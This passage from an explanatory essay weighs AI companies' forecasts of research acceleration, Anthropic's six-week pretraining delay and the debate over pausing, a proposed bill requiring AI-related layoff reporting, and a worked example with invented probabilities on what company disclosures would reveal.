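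Waiting for proof makes sense only if the proof will arrive in time. Anthropic's filing says much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators", and Zinner explains that by the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. On 2 November, the company added to its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

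Forecasts about AI have erred in both directions. In McKinsey's surveys, more than twice as many respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce as later reported that it had. Forecasts of AI research, however, have recently been too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz, while METR estimated about 2. Executives may be too optimistic about how quickly organisations change, and people who study AI can still underestimate how quickly the technology improves.

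A stronger objection is that a company's forecast about itself is almost impossible to check. Zinner notes that the filing omits the names of the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and any date. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a prediction of rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm regulators. Repeated warnings that outsiders can't test may also become less convincing, like layoff announcements followed by rehiring.

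If the precaution in the example cost 20 instead of 1, the chance of harm would have to exceed 40% to justify it. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. These measures cost much less than stopping research, so a modest probability of harm is enough to justify them.

A company gives up more by delaying a model. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks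 would use up 12% to 23% of such a lead if Chinese developers kept going and other American ones paused too.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the delay is too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would have to wait for its benefits. Both are acting on forecasts, but they disagree about how long safety research will take and whether China would agree to slow down. A better estimate of AI's current capability would not settle either question.

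### What companies could disclose

Hawley and Senator Mark Warner's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation* (2025), from Warner's office. The reports would also cover hiring, according to Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025). The machine-written news site Machine Herald (2026) adds that companies would file every quarter and include jobs left unfilled because of automation, so the reports would capture hiring freezes.

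The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 5 November 2025 (U.S. Congress, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). By 3 August 2026, the only enacted law in a tracker of federal AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which is on another subject. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

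Even if it passes, employers would have to decide which job cuts AI caused. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six recent bills on AI and work and questions whether anyone can do this reliably. In New York, none of the first 160 or so companies ticked the automation box, which suggests that many employers would report nothing. GovAI also warns that lawmakers could waste resources by overreacting to fears of job losses, or leave workers without support by preparing too little.

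It would be more useful to ask whether an AI system was already doing the work when the company made the cut, and with what results. In the example at the start, companies had a 30% chance of announcing cuts if AI could do the job and a 20% chance if it couldn't. The table splits those announcements into two groups, again with invented numbers.

| What the company reports | Probability if AI can do the job | Probability if it can't | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
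|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI was already doing the work, with measured results | 15% | 1% | 15 | 79% |
| The company expects AI to do the work | 15% | 19% | 0.79 | 16% |
| Either, with no way to tell which | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |

In the first case, one extra answer turns a weak signal into a strong one. In the second, the estimate falls slightly below the original 20%, because a company with good results would probably have reported them. The question is useful only if false answers are rare, so companies would need to give figures that auditors can check. For a support department, these could include the share of enquiries that AI closes without human help and how many customers return with the same problem. The company should also name the model and the date.

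AI developers could make their forecasts checkable without helping competitors. Anthropic could give METR a dated forecast of its next models' scores and say what result would show that the expected doubling had not happened. METR could publish the forecast a year later, when the details would be of little use to competitors. After a few rounds, outsiders would know how often Anthropic's forecasts come true and could use that record to assign a likelihood ratio to the next one.
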